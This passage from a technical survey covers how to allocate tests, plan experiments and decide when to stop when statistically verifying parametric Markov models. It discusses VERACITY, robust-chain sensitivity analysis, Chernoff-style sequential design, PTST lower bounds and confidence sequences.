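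Neither paper compares its plans with an exact solution, so the experiments cannot show how far the approximate plans fall short of optimal. This comparison is feasible for the six-state model, since ten traces of ten steps involve at most 28 million combinations of system state and counts, excluding the step number. If both transitions share one parameter, the number falls to about 31,000. An exact solution would show whether temporal difference search comes close to the best possible plan or is just better than weak alternatives.

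A more demanding test would also give the two parameters different true values and keep their counts separate. The planner would then have to identify which parameter matters for the property, which is the main reason for choosing tests by their effect on the verdict. Every system in both papers was simulated from the parametric model that the program used for inference, so the experiments don't show what happens when the model is wrong either.

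### Tests since 2025

Work from 2026 uses larger models but has somewhat different goals. The Bayes-adaptive planner of Hau and Abate learns a policy that completes a task, rather than trying to reach a verdict with few tests. Schnitzer and colleagues use collected data to guide further sampling in parametric MDPs. Whenever the number of observations of any state-action pair doubles, their program recalculates the possible transition probabilities. It then samples with the policy that would be best if the remaining uncertainty resolved in the agent's favour. This rule takes far less computation than planning over beliefs, but it is designed to find a good policy with guaranteed performance.

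On a Mars-rover model with 1.7 million states, they collected 100,000 traces with uniformly random actions. With a separate interval for each distinct transition probability, they could only place the value of the optimal policy between 0 and 0.877. Using the known relations between the probabilities narrowed the range to between 0.599 and 0.635 with the same traces. When they also used the data to guide sampling, these relations reduced the number of traces needed for a given guarantee by up to a factor of ten. All the guided versions followed the same optimistic rule, so the experiment does not measure what the rule contributes.

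Kueffner and colleagues choose the action with the highest current value estimate at each step until the run reaches a goal or can no longer reach one. Their best methods needed about 50 times fewer samples on average than an earlier tool. Much of the improvement comes from combining sampling and calculation more closely. With Hoeffding's bound, a standard type, a version that recalculated its estimates only after large batches of runs needed about 22 times as many samples as the best method for each model. A version that could update its estimates after every sample needed 2.7 times as many with the same type of bound, and the best new bounds reduced this to 1.3. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that reliable estimates during sampling direct the runs towards the relevant parts of the model. The two versions also divide the allowed error probability differently, which may explain part of the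 gap. Both choose actions by the same rule, so the comparison does not show how many samples the rule saves.

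## Dividing tests by sensitivity, reachability and cost

Planning over beliefs picks the next action. Many test programmes instead fix how often to test each part and then run the tests in any order, perhaps because separate teams run them or because every new setup takes a day. The tester then needs to decide only what share of the tests each part gets. That share depends on how strongly the part affects the property, how noisy its results are, what a test costs and how easily the tester can reach the part.

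### Two components in series

Suppose a system works only if both of its components work. They succeed independently with probabilities $p_1=0.99$ and $p_2=0.8$, so the system's reliability is $R=p_1p_2=0.792$. The tester runs $n_1$ tests of one and $n_2$ of the other, and multiplies the observed success rates. An error in the first rate changes the product by $p_2$ times that error, and vice versa. Leaving out a negligible term, the variance of the estimate is

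$$\frac{p_2^2\,p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_1^2\,p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}.$$

If the total number of tests is fixed, the variance is smallest when one more test would reduce both terms equally. This gives

$$n_i\ \propto\ \left|\frac{\partial R}{\partial p_i}\right|\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)},$$

which is sensitivity times noise. The values are $0.8\times0.0995=0.080$ and $0.99\times0.4=0.396$, so the weaker component gets $0.396/0.476$, or 83%, of the tests. For a standard error of 0.02 the tester needs 566 tests with this split and 816 with an equal split, about 44% more.

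Using the rule requires knowing the success rates that the tests are meant to estimate. *An allocation scheme for estimating the reliability of a parallel-series system* (2012) therefore uses sequential schemes, which revise the division of tests as results come in.

A stronger component sometimes needs more tests than a weaker one. If the same two components are in parallel, so that the system fails only when both fail, 83% of the tests should go to the stronger one. An error in the stronger one's failure rate is multiplied by the weaker one's failure rate of 0.2, while an error in the weaker one's failure rate is multiplied by only 0.01.

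When a test of component $i$ costs $c_i$ and the total budget is fixed, the right-hand side of the rule is divided by $\sqrt{c_i}$. If a test of the weaker component in the series system costs four times as much as a test of the other, the weaker component's share of the tests falls from 83% to 71%, but it receives 91% of the money.

The tester may also be able to test the assembled system. For two components in series, *Advances in Data Combination, Analysis and Collection for System Reliability Assessment* (2007) finds that component tests alone are best if a system test costs at least as much as testing both components once, and system tests alone are best if all three tests cost the same. In the example above, the best choice changes from system tests to component tests when a system test costs 1.37 times as much as a component test. However, only system tests can detect interference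 between the components, so a tester who is unsure of the system's structure should run some anyway.

### VERACITY

*Quantitative Verification with Adaptive Uncertainty Reduction* (Alasmari, Calinescu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to parametric Markov chains whose components can be tested separately. Its tool, VERACITY, works in rounds. It calculates a confidence interval for each parameter, obtains a closed-form expression for each property from a model checker, and combines the two into an interval $[l_i,u_i]$ for the property. If the required bound $b_i$ lies outside the interval, that requirement is settled. Otherwise the tool divides the next round's budget $B$ among the components.

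Before dividing the tests, the tool chooses which requirements count. It drops the settled ones, then looks for one that is probably violated, because one violation ends the whole process. An upper limit $b_i$ is probably violated if it is close to $l_i$, the lower end of the interval, because most of the interval then lies above the limit. The tool compares the distance from $b_i$ to $l_i$ with the distance from $b_i$ to the upper end. For a lower limit, the two ends are swapped. If the first distance is less than 15% of the second for any requirement, only the requirement with the lowest ratio counts in this round. Otherwise, all the open requirements count.

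Each requirement that counts gets a weight, which is high when the bound lies near the middle of a wide interval:

$$w_i=\frac{u_i-l_i}{\max\{|b_i-\tfrac12(l_i+u_i)|,\ 10^{-6}\}}.$$

The relevance of component $j$ and its number of tests are then

$$r_j=\sum_i w_i\sum_{p\,\in\,j}\left|\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial p}\right|,\qquad n_j=\left\lfloor\frac{B}{c_j}\cdot\frac{r_j}{\sum_k r_k}\right\rfloor,$$

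where $f_i$ is the expression for property $i$, the inner sum runs over the component's parameters, and the derivatives use the observed frequencies. In a first round without data, the tool splits the budget equally among the untested components.

With a single requirement the weight cancels, so only the derivatives and costs matter. For the series system with equal costs, the derivatives are 0.8 and 0.99, and VERACITY would give the weaker component 55% of the tests, while the best split gives it 83%. VERACITY's split therefore needs 32% more tests for the same precision, only a little better than the 44% for an equal split. The rule leaves out the noise $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it ignores the fact that tests of a component with a success rate of 0.99 nearly always give the same result. It also ignores how many tests each component has already had, a factor Alasmari and colleagues plan to add.

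They argue that no strategy can guarantee the lowest cost. Suppose two web services must both respond with probability at least 0.9. If one of them never responds, testing only that one quickly shows that the requirement fails, but the tester doesn't know in advance which one to test. The series system also fails this requirement, and tests of the weaker component alone can show it, since the product can't exceed 0.8. By a normal approximation at the 95% level, this takes about 44 tests, compared with 53 for the split that minimises the variance. Splitting tests to estimate $R$ most precisely therefore doesn't always give a verdict with the fewest tests.

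### Results for two systems

The main example is a tele-assistance system for patients with a chronic illness. It calls a medical analysis service, a pharmacy service and an alarm service, whose success probabilities the tester doesn't know. One of the system's three requirements is that a request ends in a service failure with probability below 0.04. When the true success probabilities were 0.99, 0.95 and 0.94, VERACITY confirmed all three requirements at the 95% level at a testing cost of 55,000, compared with 125,000 when each round's budget was divided equally.

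Alasmari and colleagues then generated 33 scenarios for this system, with random parameter values and bounds, and 30 for a web shop. The shop has new versions of its login, payment and two shipping components. In a second set of runs, they gave each component a random test cost between 1 and 5. The table shows the number of scenarios in which VERACITY cost less than the equal division, and the median saving.

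| System | Cost per test | 90% level | 95% level | 99% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tele-assistance | equal | 23 of 33; 1,988 | 26 of 33; 25,957 | 28 of 33; 25,902 |
| Tele-assistance | 1 to 5 | 27 of 33; 29,973 | 25 of 33; 19,985 | 32 of 33; 639,617 |
| Web shop | equal | 24 of 30; 5,000 | 22 of 30; 10,000 | 21 of 30; 11,000 |
| Web shop | 1 to 5 | 21 of 30; 4,000 | 23 of 30; 19,000 | 22 of 30; 59,000 |

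With unequal costs, the equal division needed a median of 33%, 42% and 335% more budget than VERACITY at the three levels for tele-assistance, and 16%, 26% and 38% more for the web shop. VERACITY saved the most where testing was expensive. In the web shop with equal costs, it at least halved every budget that would otherwise have exceeded 400,000.

VERACITY did no better than the equal division in up to 10 of the 33 tele-assistance scenarios and 9 of the 30 web-shop scenarios. Alasmari and colleagues attribute this to an equal division that was already nearly optimal, unlucky random test results, or default settings that suited the scenario badly. The losses were mostly small and occurred where little testing was necessary.

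In ten scenarios, rounds of 80,000 tests led to clearly higher total costs than rounds of 10,000, because the tool had few chances to adapt. Rounds smaller than 10,000 did not reduce the number of tests further, and each halving of the round size roughly doubled the computing time.

These comparisons are all with an equal division, so they don't show how close VERACITY comes to the best possible division. The scenarios also draw success probabilities from the whole range from 0 to 1. Real services usually succeed most of the time, and near 1 the noise varies much more from one component to another (it is four times as high at 0.8 as at 0.99). Ignoring the noise could therefore do more harm in practice than in these experiments.

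### Including the width of each interval

Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, ask how one more sample would change the verification result. A robust Markov chain replaces each uncertain probability with a range, and a solver computes the worst outcome the ranges allow. Badings and colleagues make the ranges depend on the sample sizes $N_i$ and differentiate the worst-case bound with respect to each $N_i$.

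In the example, a vehicle follows a fixed route to deliver a package in an area with five types of terrain, each with its own unknown probability of slipping. The aim is to tighten the upper bound on the vehicle's expected travel time.

| Terrain | Samples so far | Estimated slip probability | Change in travel time per unit of slip probability | Change in upper bound per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
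| 1 | 12 | 0.50 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 36 | 0.42 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.63 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 0.53 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 22 | 0.41 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

Choosing tests by how much one more sample lowers the bound favours terrain 1, whereas choosing by ordinary sensitivity favours terrain 4, as VERACITY's rule would. Terrain 4 already has 60 samples, so one more hardly narrows its range. Terrain 1 has only 12, and one more there lowers the bound about 40 times as much. Terrain 3 gets no samples under either criterion because the vehicle's route never crosses it.

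Computing every derivative is slow when a model has thousands of parameters, so Badings and colleagues use a single linear program to find the largest one. For a grid with 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, computing the worst-case bound took 340 seconds. Computing all the derivatives took another 160 seconds, while finding only the largest took 3.5 seconds.

They tested the method on a grid with 100 terrain types and on a drone model with 1,053 parameters, starting with 100 samples of each parameter. In both, sampling wherever the derivative was largest brought the bound close to the true value faster than sampling uniformly, sampling the widest interval, or sampling by interval width weighted by how often the system visits the relevant states. The grid suits the method because ten of the terrain types cover half of the states and so matter much more than the rest.

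The calculation assumes that a new sample leaves the estimated probability unchanged and only narrows its range. The expected-count shortcut makes the same assumption, but the assumption does less harm in this calculation because a narrower range can never worsen a worst-case bound, so a useful test cannot get a negative score. The ranking can still be wrong while the estimates are poor.

The experiments use Hoeffding intervals, whose width depends on the number of samples but not on the observed frequency. For the series system, these intervals would eventually place about 54% of the tests on the weaker component, again far from 83%. An interval that narrows when nearly all results agree would correct this. The method also requires direct access to every parameter, and it covers only Markov chains, which have no choice of actions.

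Gall and colleagues avoid the large equation systems by estimating derivatives from simulated runs. If a run $\omega$ has probability $\Pr(\omega)$ and $r(\omega)$ is 1 when it ends in failure and 0 otherwise, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb E[r]=\mathbb E\!\left[r(\omega)\,\frac{\partial \log \Pr(\omega)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

The logarithm turns the product of transition probabilities into a sum, so the program adds one term per step. For the docking vehicle with $\theta_1=0.2$ and $\theta_2=0.1$, a miss followed by a collision contributes $1/0.2=5$ to the derivative for $\theta_1$ and $1/0.1=10$ to the one for $\theta_2$. If the vehicle always retries, averaging over all runs gives derivatives of 0.149 and 0.238. The estimate is unbiased if runs end with probability 1, and the program doesn't need to store the whole model. Gall and colleagues use this estimate to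 optimise parameters rather than to choose tests. It could replace the derivatives in VERACITY's rule when a model is too large to solve, although estimating them for a rare failure would require many simulated runs.

### Parts that the tester must reach first

If the tester could place the docking vehicle in any state, the rule of sensitivity times noise would assign 45% of the tests to docking attempts and 55% to retries. In a real run, the vehicle can retry only when it is misaligned, so some divisions are impossible.

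Flow constraints describe the possible ones. Let $\lambda(s,a)$ be the long-run share of steps in which the system is in state $s$ and the tester takes action $a$. The system must leave each state as often as it enters it:

$$\sum_a\lambda(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}\lambda(s',a')\,T(s',a',s),\qquad \sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)=1,\qquad \lambda\ge0.$$

Any shares that satisfy these equations correspond to a memoryless strategy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\lambda(s,a)/\sum_b\lambda(s,b)$.

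Suppose again that the vehicle can reverse into the misaligned position and that resets take no steps. If the tester never aborts, the constraints reduce to

$$\lambda_{\text{retry}}=0.2\,\lambda_{\text{dock}}+\lambda_{\text{reverse}},\qquad \lambda_{\text{dock}}+\lambda_{\text{reverse}}+\lambda_{\text{retry}}=1.$$

The noise terms are 0.4 for docking and 0.3 for a retry. Multiplied by the derivatives above, they give 0.0595 and 0.0714, so the tester minimises

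$$\frac{0.0595^2}{\lambda_{\text{dock}}}+\frac{0.0714^2}{\lambda_{\text{retry}}}.$$

| Design | Docking attempts | Retries | Reversing moves | Steps needed for equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reverse | 83% | 17% | 0% | 1.47 |
| Best reachable design | 43% | 33% | 24% | 1 |
| Direct access to every state | 45% | 55% | 0% | 0.72 |

The best reachable design uses almost a quarter of its steps on moves that provide no data, but it still needs far fewer steps than waiting for misses to occur. The tester carries it out by reversing in 36% of approaches and docking in the rest.

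### Finding the best visit frequencies

The objective above is convex and the constraints are linear, so standard solvers find the optimum even when there are many states. Tarbouriech and Lazaric (2019), in *Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, use this to measure an unknown quantity in every state. They give the example of a single mobile station that measures pollution at several sites. If $\sigma^2(s)$ is the variance of a measurement in state $s$, they minimise the average of

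$$\frac{\sigma^2(s)}{\sum_a\lambda(s,a)}$$

over all states, subject to the flow constraints.

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm solves this by replacing the convex problem with a series of linear ones. Each linear problem is an ordinary MDP in which the reward for a visit is how much it would currently reduce the objective. Suppose the docking vehicle has never reversed in the runs so far. The reward for an action is its numerator in the objective divided by the square of its current share, which makes a retry 36 times as valuable as a docking attempt. The best strategy for these rewards is to reverse and retry every time. The algorithm mixes some of this strategy into the existing frequencies, recalculates the rewards and repeats. As retries accumulate, their reward falls and docking becomes worthwhile again.

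Tarbouriech and Lazaric run each strategy on the real system for a while before recalculating. They don't know the variances, so they use optimistic estimates, which send the system to poorly measured states. On random MDPs with five states, the error was 31% above the long-run optimum after 500 steps and 10% above it after 1,000, compared with 218% and 104% when actions were chosen uniformly at random. With ten states, the figures were 35% and 19%, compared with 198% and 115% for random actions.

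The method requires the transition probabilities in advance, and every strategy must keep visiting every state. The second condition rules out any model in which some strategy can avoid a state entirely. Long-run frequencies can also mislead a tester with a small budget. Tarbouriech and Lazaric describe three states in a row, where only the two outer ones are noisy. The long-run optimum divides the time between the outer states but hardly ever crosses the middle, so a short experiment may never reach the far side. They add a term that favours strategies which move around quickly, though this makes the long-run estimates somewhat less precise.

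Mutný, Janik and Krause (2022), in *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains*, avoid the problem by planning for runs of fixed length. They keep separate visit frequencies for each step of a run, so the plan counts only visits that are possible within that length. They also use measurements in one state to help predict those in similar states. For example, when a drone surveys a tree species, the slope and height of one sector help to predict the next.

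The most useful addition by Mutný and colleagues is to choose each new strategy based on the states that earlier runs visited. A single randomised strategy run twenty times may, by chance, visit some states too often and miss others. In simulated grids, adapting the strategy came much closer to the optimum than repeating a fixed one. One Frank–Wolfe step per run was enough, and for short runs it did better than solving each problem fully. This method also requires known transition probabilities.

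### Unknown transitions and a single property

In verification, the objective and the flow constraints both depend on the transition probabilities, which the tester is trying to learn. If the docking vehicle missed half the time instead of 20% of the time, the best share of reversing moves would fall from 24% to 12.5%. A tester can plan with the current estimates and update the plan after each batch.

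Tarbouriech, Shekhar and colleagues (2020), in *Active Model Estimation in Markov Decision Processes*, start without known transition probabilities and aim to estimate all of them. The 2019 analysis doesn't carry over, because it treats measurements as independent of the system's movements, and here each movement is itself the measurement. They minimise an upper bound on the error instead. For large samples, it is proportional to the average of

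$$\frac{V(s,a)}{\sqrt{\lambda(s,a)}},$$

where $V(s,a)$ measures how noisy the transition is. The resulting algorithm performs poorly early on. A simpler rule that spreads visits widely, with more weight on noisy transitions, did better with few samples and about as well with many.

Neither objective distinguishes between transitions that matter for a property and those that don't. Tarbouriech and colleagues warn that when the aim is to reduce the largest error, one very noisy but uninteresting transition can take up most of the testing.

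Mutný and colleagues include a way to be selective. Their objective can target any linear combination of the unknowns, such as an average over a few locations. For a property, the natural choice is the combination given by its derivatives $g_i$ with respect to the parameters. If each observation informs one parameter, the objective becomes

$$\sum_i\frac{g_i^2\,\theta_i(1-\theta_i)}{n_i},$$

which is the variance formula from the series system, now with the flow constraints added. For the docking vehicle, the change is small. A design that minimises the sum of the two parameters' variances has 57% docking attempts and 27% retries, and needs only 5% more steps than the design for the collision probability. With many irrelevant parameters the difference would be much larger, since each of them has $g_i=0$ and needs no tests.

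Methods with other goals divide the samples differently. *SaVeR* (2024) evaluates a single given policy, and samples each action in proportion to the probability that the policy takes it times the noise in its result. If the policy takes one action 90% of the time with noise 0.1 and another 10% of the time with noise 0.5, the rarer action gets 36% of the samples. *Optimal Data Acquisition for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) looks for the best policy, and chooses sampling frequencies that make the probability of picking a wrong one fall as fast as possible. This goal is closer to verification than minimising variance is, because it ends in a decision, but the decision is which policy is best rather than whether a property holds.

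The derivative at a single point can also be zero for a relevant parameter. In the two-brake example, the vehicle veers off the road if exactly one brake grips, and the derivative with respect to the left brake's parameter is $1-2\theta_2$. If both estimates are 0.5, both derivatives are zero, and a rule based on them gives no reason to test either brake. Averaging the squared derivatives over the current belief avoids this. Under uniform priors the average is 1/3 for each brake, so both get tests, while a parameter that never affects the property still gets none.

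## How many samples a reliable verdict needs and when to stop

Instead of the confidence $C$, a regulator or customer who does not share the tester's prior may ask for a guarantee that the probability of a wrong verdict is at most $\delta$, whatever the true parameters are. This guarantee requires a minimum number of samples, however the tester chooses the tests, and it restricts when the tester may stop.

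### The lower bound

*Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (Ariu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum number of samples needed for policy testing, or deciding whether a given policy's value exceeds a threshold. The value is a discounted sum of rewards. With a single reward of 1 for a collision and a discount factor $\gamma$, it equals the probability of a collision in a run that ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$.

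The derivation compares the true model $p$ with a model $q$ that has the opposite answer. A tester who must be right about both needs data that tell them apart. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how well one observation does this: it is the average logarithm of the factor by which an observation from $p$ favours $p$ over $q$. For a transition with probability $a$ under $p$ and $b$ under $q$, it is

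$$\mathrm{kl}(a,b)=a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

The bound then takes three steps.

1. The logarithms add up over the experiment. If the tester samples action $a$ in state $s$ a total of $N_{sa}$ times, their expected sum is $\sum_{s,a}\mathbb E_p[N_{sa}]\,\mathrm{KL}_{sa}(p,q)$. The tester's rule for choosing actions cancels out, as it does in Bayes' rule.
2. The verdict is a function of the data, so it cannot separate the two models better than the data do. The verdict that is correct for $p$ has probability at least $1-\delta$ under $p$ and at most $\delta$ under $q$. The sum is therefore at least $\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\delta)$.
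3. This holds for every $q$ with the opposite answer, so the nearest one sets the requirement.

If the tester samples each state-action pair in a fixed proportion $\omega_{sa}$, the expected number of samples $\tau$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_p[\tau]\ \ge\ \frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\delta,\delta)}{\inf_q\sum_{s,a}\omega_{sa}\,\mathrm{KL}_{sa}(p,q)}.$$

For small $\delta$ the numerator is close to $\ln(1/\delta)$.

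A tester deciding whether a single unknown probability $\theta$ is above or below 0.5, with $\delta=0.01$, needs about 230 samples if $\theta=0.6$. The nearest models with the opposite answer lie just below 0.5, so the divergence is $\mathrm{kl}(0.6,0.5)=0.0201$, and the sample count is $\ln 100/0.0201$. If $\theta=0.51$, the divergence is 0.0002 and the tester needs about 23,000 samples. Being ten times closer to the threshold therefore requires a hundred times as many samples, while reducing $\delta$ from 0.01 to 0.001 requires only 50% more.

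### Wald, Chernoff and the gap between hypotheses

Many of these tests are needed because the tester doesn't know how close $\theta$ is to the threshold. A tester who knows that $\theta$ is either 0.4 or 0.6 can stop as soon as successes outnumber failures by 12, or the reverse. This takes 59 tests on average and gives the wrong verdict 0.8% of the time. But if $\theta$ is 0.51, the same rule is wrong 38% of the time.

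The rule is an example of Wald's sequential probability ratio test from 1945. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) explains that Wald's method gives a rule for when to stop repeating a given experiment, and that Chernoff's 1959 work adds a rule for choosing which experiment to run next. Testing hypotheses by chosen experiments therefore began with Chernoff's work.

*Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1973), a later survey, describes the procedure. After each result, the tester treats the current best estimate as true and picks the experiment, or random mixture of experiments, that gives the most KL information against the nearest alternative. Sampling stops once the posterior probability of one hypothesis is about as small as the cost of a test relative to the cost of an error. Chernoff proved that this procedure is optimal in the limit as the cost of a test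 approaches zero, when there are finitely many possible states of nature. *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended the result to infinitely many states.

The optimality no longer holds when the two hypotheses share a border, because the information against the nearest alternative shrinks to zero there. Later authors therefore added an indifference zone, a range around the threshold in which either verdict is acceptable. A safety limit of 0.05 has no such zone unless someone agrees to one, for example by accepting either verdict when the true value is between 0.04 and 0.06.

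Chernoff also warned that with small samples the procedure can choose uninformative experiments early on, because it gives an estimate from a few observations as much weight as one from many. A rule based on expected entropy reduction did better in two simulated problems with error rates of roughly 5%. A tester limited to ten runs has more reason to worry about these early choices than about how the procedure performs with very many samples.

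Real procedures usually need more samples than the bound. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, measures where the excess comes from on seven published data sets and models. For Wald's test, the largest part usually arises because the test errs less often than $\delta$ allows. This explains all of the excess for the rule with a lead of 12. At $\delta=0.01$, the bound for separating 0.6 from 0.4 is 56 tests. The rule's actual error rate is 0.77%, and at that rate the bound is 59 tests, which is what the rule takes on average.

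### Why the nearest opposite model is hard to find

For the docking vehicle, the true values $\theta_1=0.2$ and $\theta_2=0.1$ give a collision probability of 0.024, which is below the limit of 0.05, so the property holds. If the tester has direct access to both transitions and divides the tests equally between them, the nearest model that violates the limit has $\theta_1\approx0.26$ and $\theta_2\approx0.15$, and the bound for $\delta=0.01$ is about 445 tests. The bound rises to about 790 if 83% of the tests are docking attempts and 17% are retries, as in runs that never reverse. Ten runs of six steps are far too few for a guarantee at this level.

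Finding the nearest opposite model is easy here because the unsafe parameter values form a convex set, so any weighted average of two unsafe values is also unsafe. The set of safe values is not convex. A vehicle with $\theta_1=0.04$ and $\theta_2=1$ collides 4% of the time because it rarely misses, and one with $\theta_1=0.9$ and $\theta_2=0.005$ collides about 4% of the time because its retries rarely cause a collision. Averaging their parameters gives a vehicle that often misses and often collides on a retry, with a collision probability of 31%.

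Ariu and colleagues give a three-state example in which two models have values of 0.87 and 0.13, both above the threshold of 0, but the model halfway between them has a value of −0.15. If the halfway model is the true one, models that give the opposite answer lie on both sides of it. A search that reduces the distance step by step can stop at one of these models and miss a nearer one elsewhere. It then overestimates the distance to the nearest such model, and a tester who relies on that estimate stops sampling too early.

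### The reversed MDP

Ariu and colleagues get around this by exchanging the objective and the constraint. Instead of looking for the smallest distance at which the answer changes, they fix a distance $\sigma$ and look for the model within it that comes closest to the opposite answer, or goes furthest beyond the threshold:

$$\min_q\ V_q\,V_p\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,a}\omega_{sa}\,\mathrm{KL}_{sa}(p,q)\le\sigma,$$

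where $V_q$ and $V_p$ are the policy's values under the two models and the threshold is 0. If the minimum is positive, every model within distance $\sigma$ has the same answer as $p$. They prove that each problem's solution determines the other's, which is not true of non-convex problems in general.

The permitted models now form a convex set, but the objective is still not convex. The reversed MDP makes the problem manageable by swapping the roles of the policy and the environment. Each of its states is a state-action pair $(s,a)$ of the original MDP, and each action is a choice of next state $s'$. The probabilities $q(s'\mid s,a)$ become the policy, and the original policy, which is known, supplies the transitions. Finding the worst model is then the same as finding the worst policy in a known MDP. Policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy in small steps, can provably reach the global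 optimum of such problems despite the non-convex objective.

The limit $\sigma$ applies to all state-action pairs together, but the convergence proof requires a separate limit for each. The algorithm therefore tries many ways of dividing $\sigma$ among the pairs, solves each case by policy gradient and keeps the lowest value.

### What the algorithm guarantees

The algorithm, PTST, samples the pairs in given proportions and updates the estimated model $\hat p_t$. It stops when every model with the opposite answer is far enough from the estimate:

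$$\inf_q\sum_{s,a}N_{sa}\,\mathrm{KL}_{sa}(\hat p_t,q)\ \ge\ \ln\frac1\delta+(|S|-1)\sum_{s,a}\ln\Bigl(e\Bigl[1+\frac{N_{sa}}{|S|-1}\Bigr]\Bigr),$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. The right-hand side is large enough that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model never gets that far from the estimate at any time. A wrong verdict would require exactly that, so its probability is at most $\delta$. Ariu and colleagues also prove that the expected number of samples divided by $\ln(1/\delta)$ approaches the lower bound as $\delta$ goes to zero.

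At ordinary error levels the second term dominates. With five states, five actions and 100 samples of each state-action pair, it is 426, while $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6 for $\delta=0.01$ and 34.5 for $\delta=10^{-15}$. Optimality as $\delta \to 0$ is therefore a poor guide to the number of samples needed at $\delta=0.01$.

The experiments used models with two, three or five states and the same number of actions, and values of $\delta$ from $10^{-15}$ to $10^{-2}$. PTST stopped earlier on average than the baseline in every case. The baseline adapted a method for finding the best policy to policy testing, and its stopping rule replaces the non-convex problem with a convex approximation. Both methods sampled all pairs equally often, so the comparison concerns only the stopping rule. Each average covers 30 instances, too few to check an error rate of 1%.

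In their experiments, Ariu and colleagues also did not run the solver that their proofs cover. That solver searches over ways to divide $\sigma$. With two states, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, values and rewards of size 1, a tolerance of 0.1 and $\sigma=0.1$, the search has about $10^{31}$ cases. They used a standard numerical optimiser instead and leave guarantees for it to future work. If the optimiser misses the worst model, PTST can stop too early and the error guarantee no longer holds.

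PTST has a further limit for physical systems because it assumes that the tester can sample any state-action pair directly, which usually requires a simulator. It also fixes the proportions $\omega$ at the start, so it is optimal only for those proportions and does not search for better ones. For the docking vehicle, the best split is about 49% docking attempts and 51% retries, but calculating it requires the true parameters, as with the earlier rules for dividing tests.

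### Stopping when the interval looks narrow enough

Many statistical model checkers use a simpler scheme. They sample, compute a confidence interval for each transition probability, derive an interval for the property's probability, and repeat until that interval is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues point out that most published versions use an interval valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but give it the full error allowance $\delta$ at every repetition. The correctness proofs of these versions are therefore wrong.

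Each look at the data adds another chance of error. With 95% intervals and equally spaced looks, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 8% for two looks, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred (by a normal approximation). Stopping at the first interval that excludes the threshold makes it more likely that the final interval is one of these misses.

Kueffner and colleagues construct a system in which stopping always produces an error. The system reaches its goal in two steps, one with unknown probability $p$ and the other with certainty. The program has hardly tested the certain step, so its interval for that step is still $[0,1]$, but it keeps testing the uncertain step, for which it has an interval $[L,U]$. Multiplying the two intervals gives $[0,U]$ for the probability of reaching the goal, whose true value is $p$. If the required width is below $p$,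 the program stops only when $U<p$, so its final interval excludes the true value. The law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far averages stray over an unlimited series of samples, implies that $U$ eventually falls below $p$ with probability 1.

For $p=0.3$ and Hoeffding intervals with an error probability of 5%, the fluctuations that the law describes reach the interval's margin only after about $10^{35}$ samples. Hoeffding intervals are also wider than necessary. At $p=0.5$, an interval with a nominal 5% error probability misses the true value less than 1% of the time in large samples. Consistent with this, Kueffner and colleagues acknowledge that they found no existing Hoeffding-based program that fails reliably. The problem matters more in practice for tighter intervals such as Clopper–Pearson, for which earlier work found stopping rules that miss the stated confidence level.

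Stopping when a Hoeffding interval for a single probability reaches a given width is harmless. The width depends only on the number of samples, so this is the same as fixing the sample size in advance. The problem arises when the results influence when the tester stops, as they do whenever the aim is a verdict.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $I_1,I_2,\dots$ that are all correct together with high probability:

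$$\Pr\bigl[\theta\in I_t\ \text{for every } t\bigr]\ge1-\delta.$$

An ordinary confidence interval guarantees $\Pr[\theta\in I_t]\ge1-\delta$ only for each $t$ separately. With a confidence sequence, the probability that every $I_t$ contains $\theta$ is at least $1-\delta$, so the tester can check the interval after each sample and stop for any reason, including that the current interval is enough to reach a verdict.

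The simplest construction divides $\delta$ among the planned looks at the data. Look $i$ can receive a share of $6/(\pi^2i^2)$, since these shares add up to 1. Shares that start at 1/2 and halve at each look also add up to 1, but they can waste data. With a Hoeffding interval computed after every 100 samples, the logarithm of the inverse share grows linearly with the sample size, so the margin never falls below 0.059 however long the test runs.

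Better constructions use the fact that successive looks share most of their data. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets on each result at odds that would be fair if the true probability were $q$. If the gambler's predictions come from a uniform prior updated after every result, the wealth after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is

$$M(q)=\frac{\int_0^1u^s(1-u)^f\,du}{q^s(1-q)^f}.$$

If $q$ is the true value, the bets are fair and the gambler's expected wealth stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$. The confidence sequence contains every value $q$ for which the wealth from betting against $q$ has not yet reached $1/\delta$.

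The table shows the results of applying this test and the threshold of Ariu and colleagues to the earlier example, assuming $\delta=0.01$ and an observed success rate equal to the true one.

| | Truth 0.6 | Truth 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound for small $\delta$ | 230 | 23,000 |
| Betting test with uniform prior | 370 | 49,000 |
| Threshold of Ariu and colleagues | 600 | 85,000 |

In an MDP, Kueffner and colleagues divide $\delta$ among the state-action pairs and run a separate sequence for each. The division is fairly cheap because the cost is logarithmic. With 1,000 pairs, $\ln(1/\delta)$ rises from 4.6 to 11.5 for $\delta=0.01$. Their most successful method, the value test, avoids estimating each transition probability. It directly bounds the average value of the next state, which is the quantity the model checker needs, and so avoids dividing the allowance again among the possible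 next states. (All of this assumes that the tester knows which transitions are possible.)

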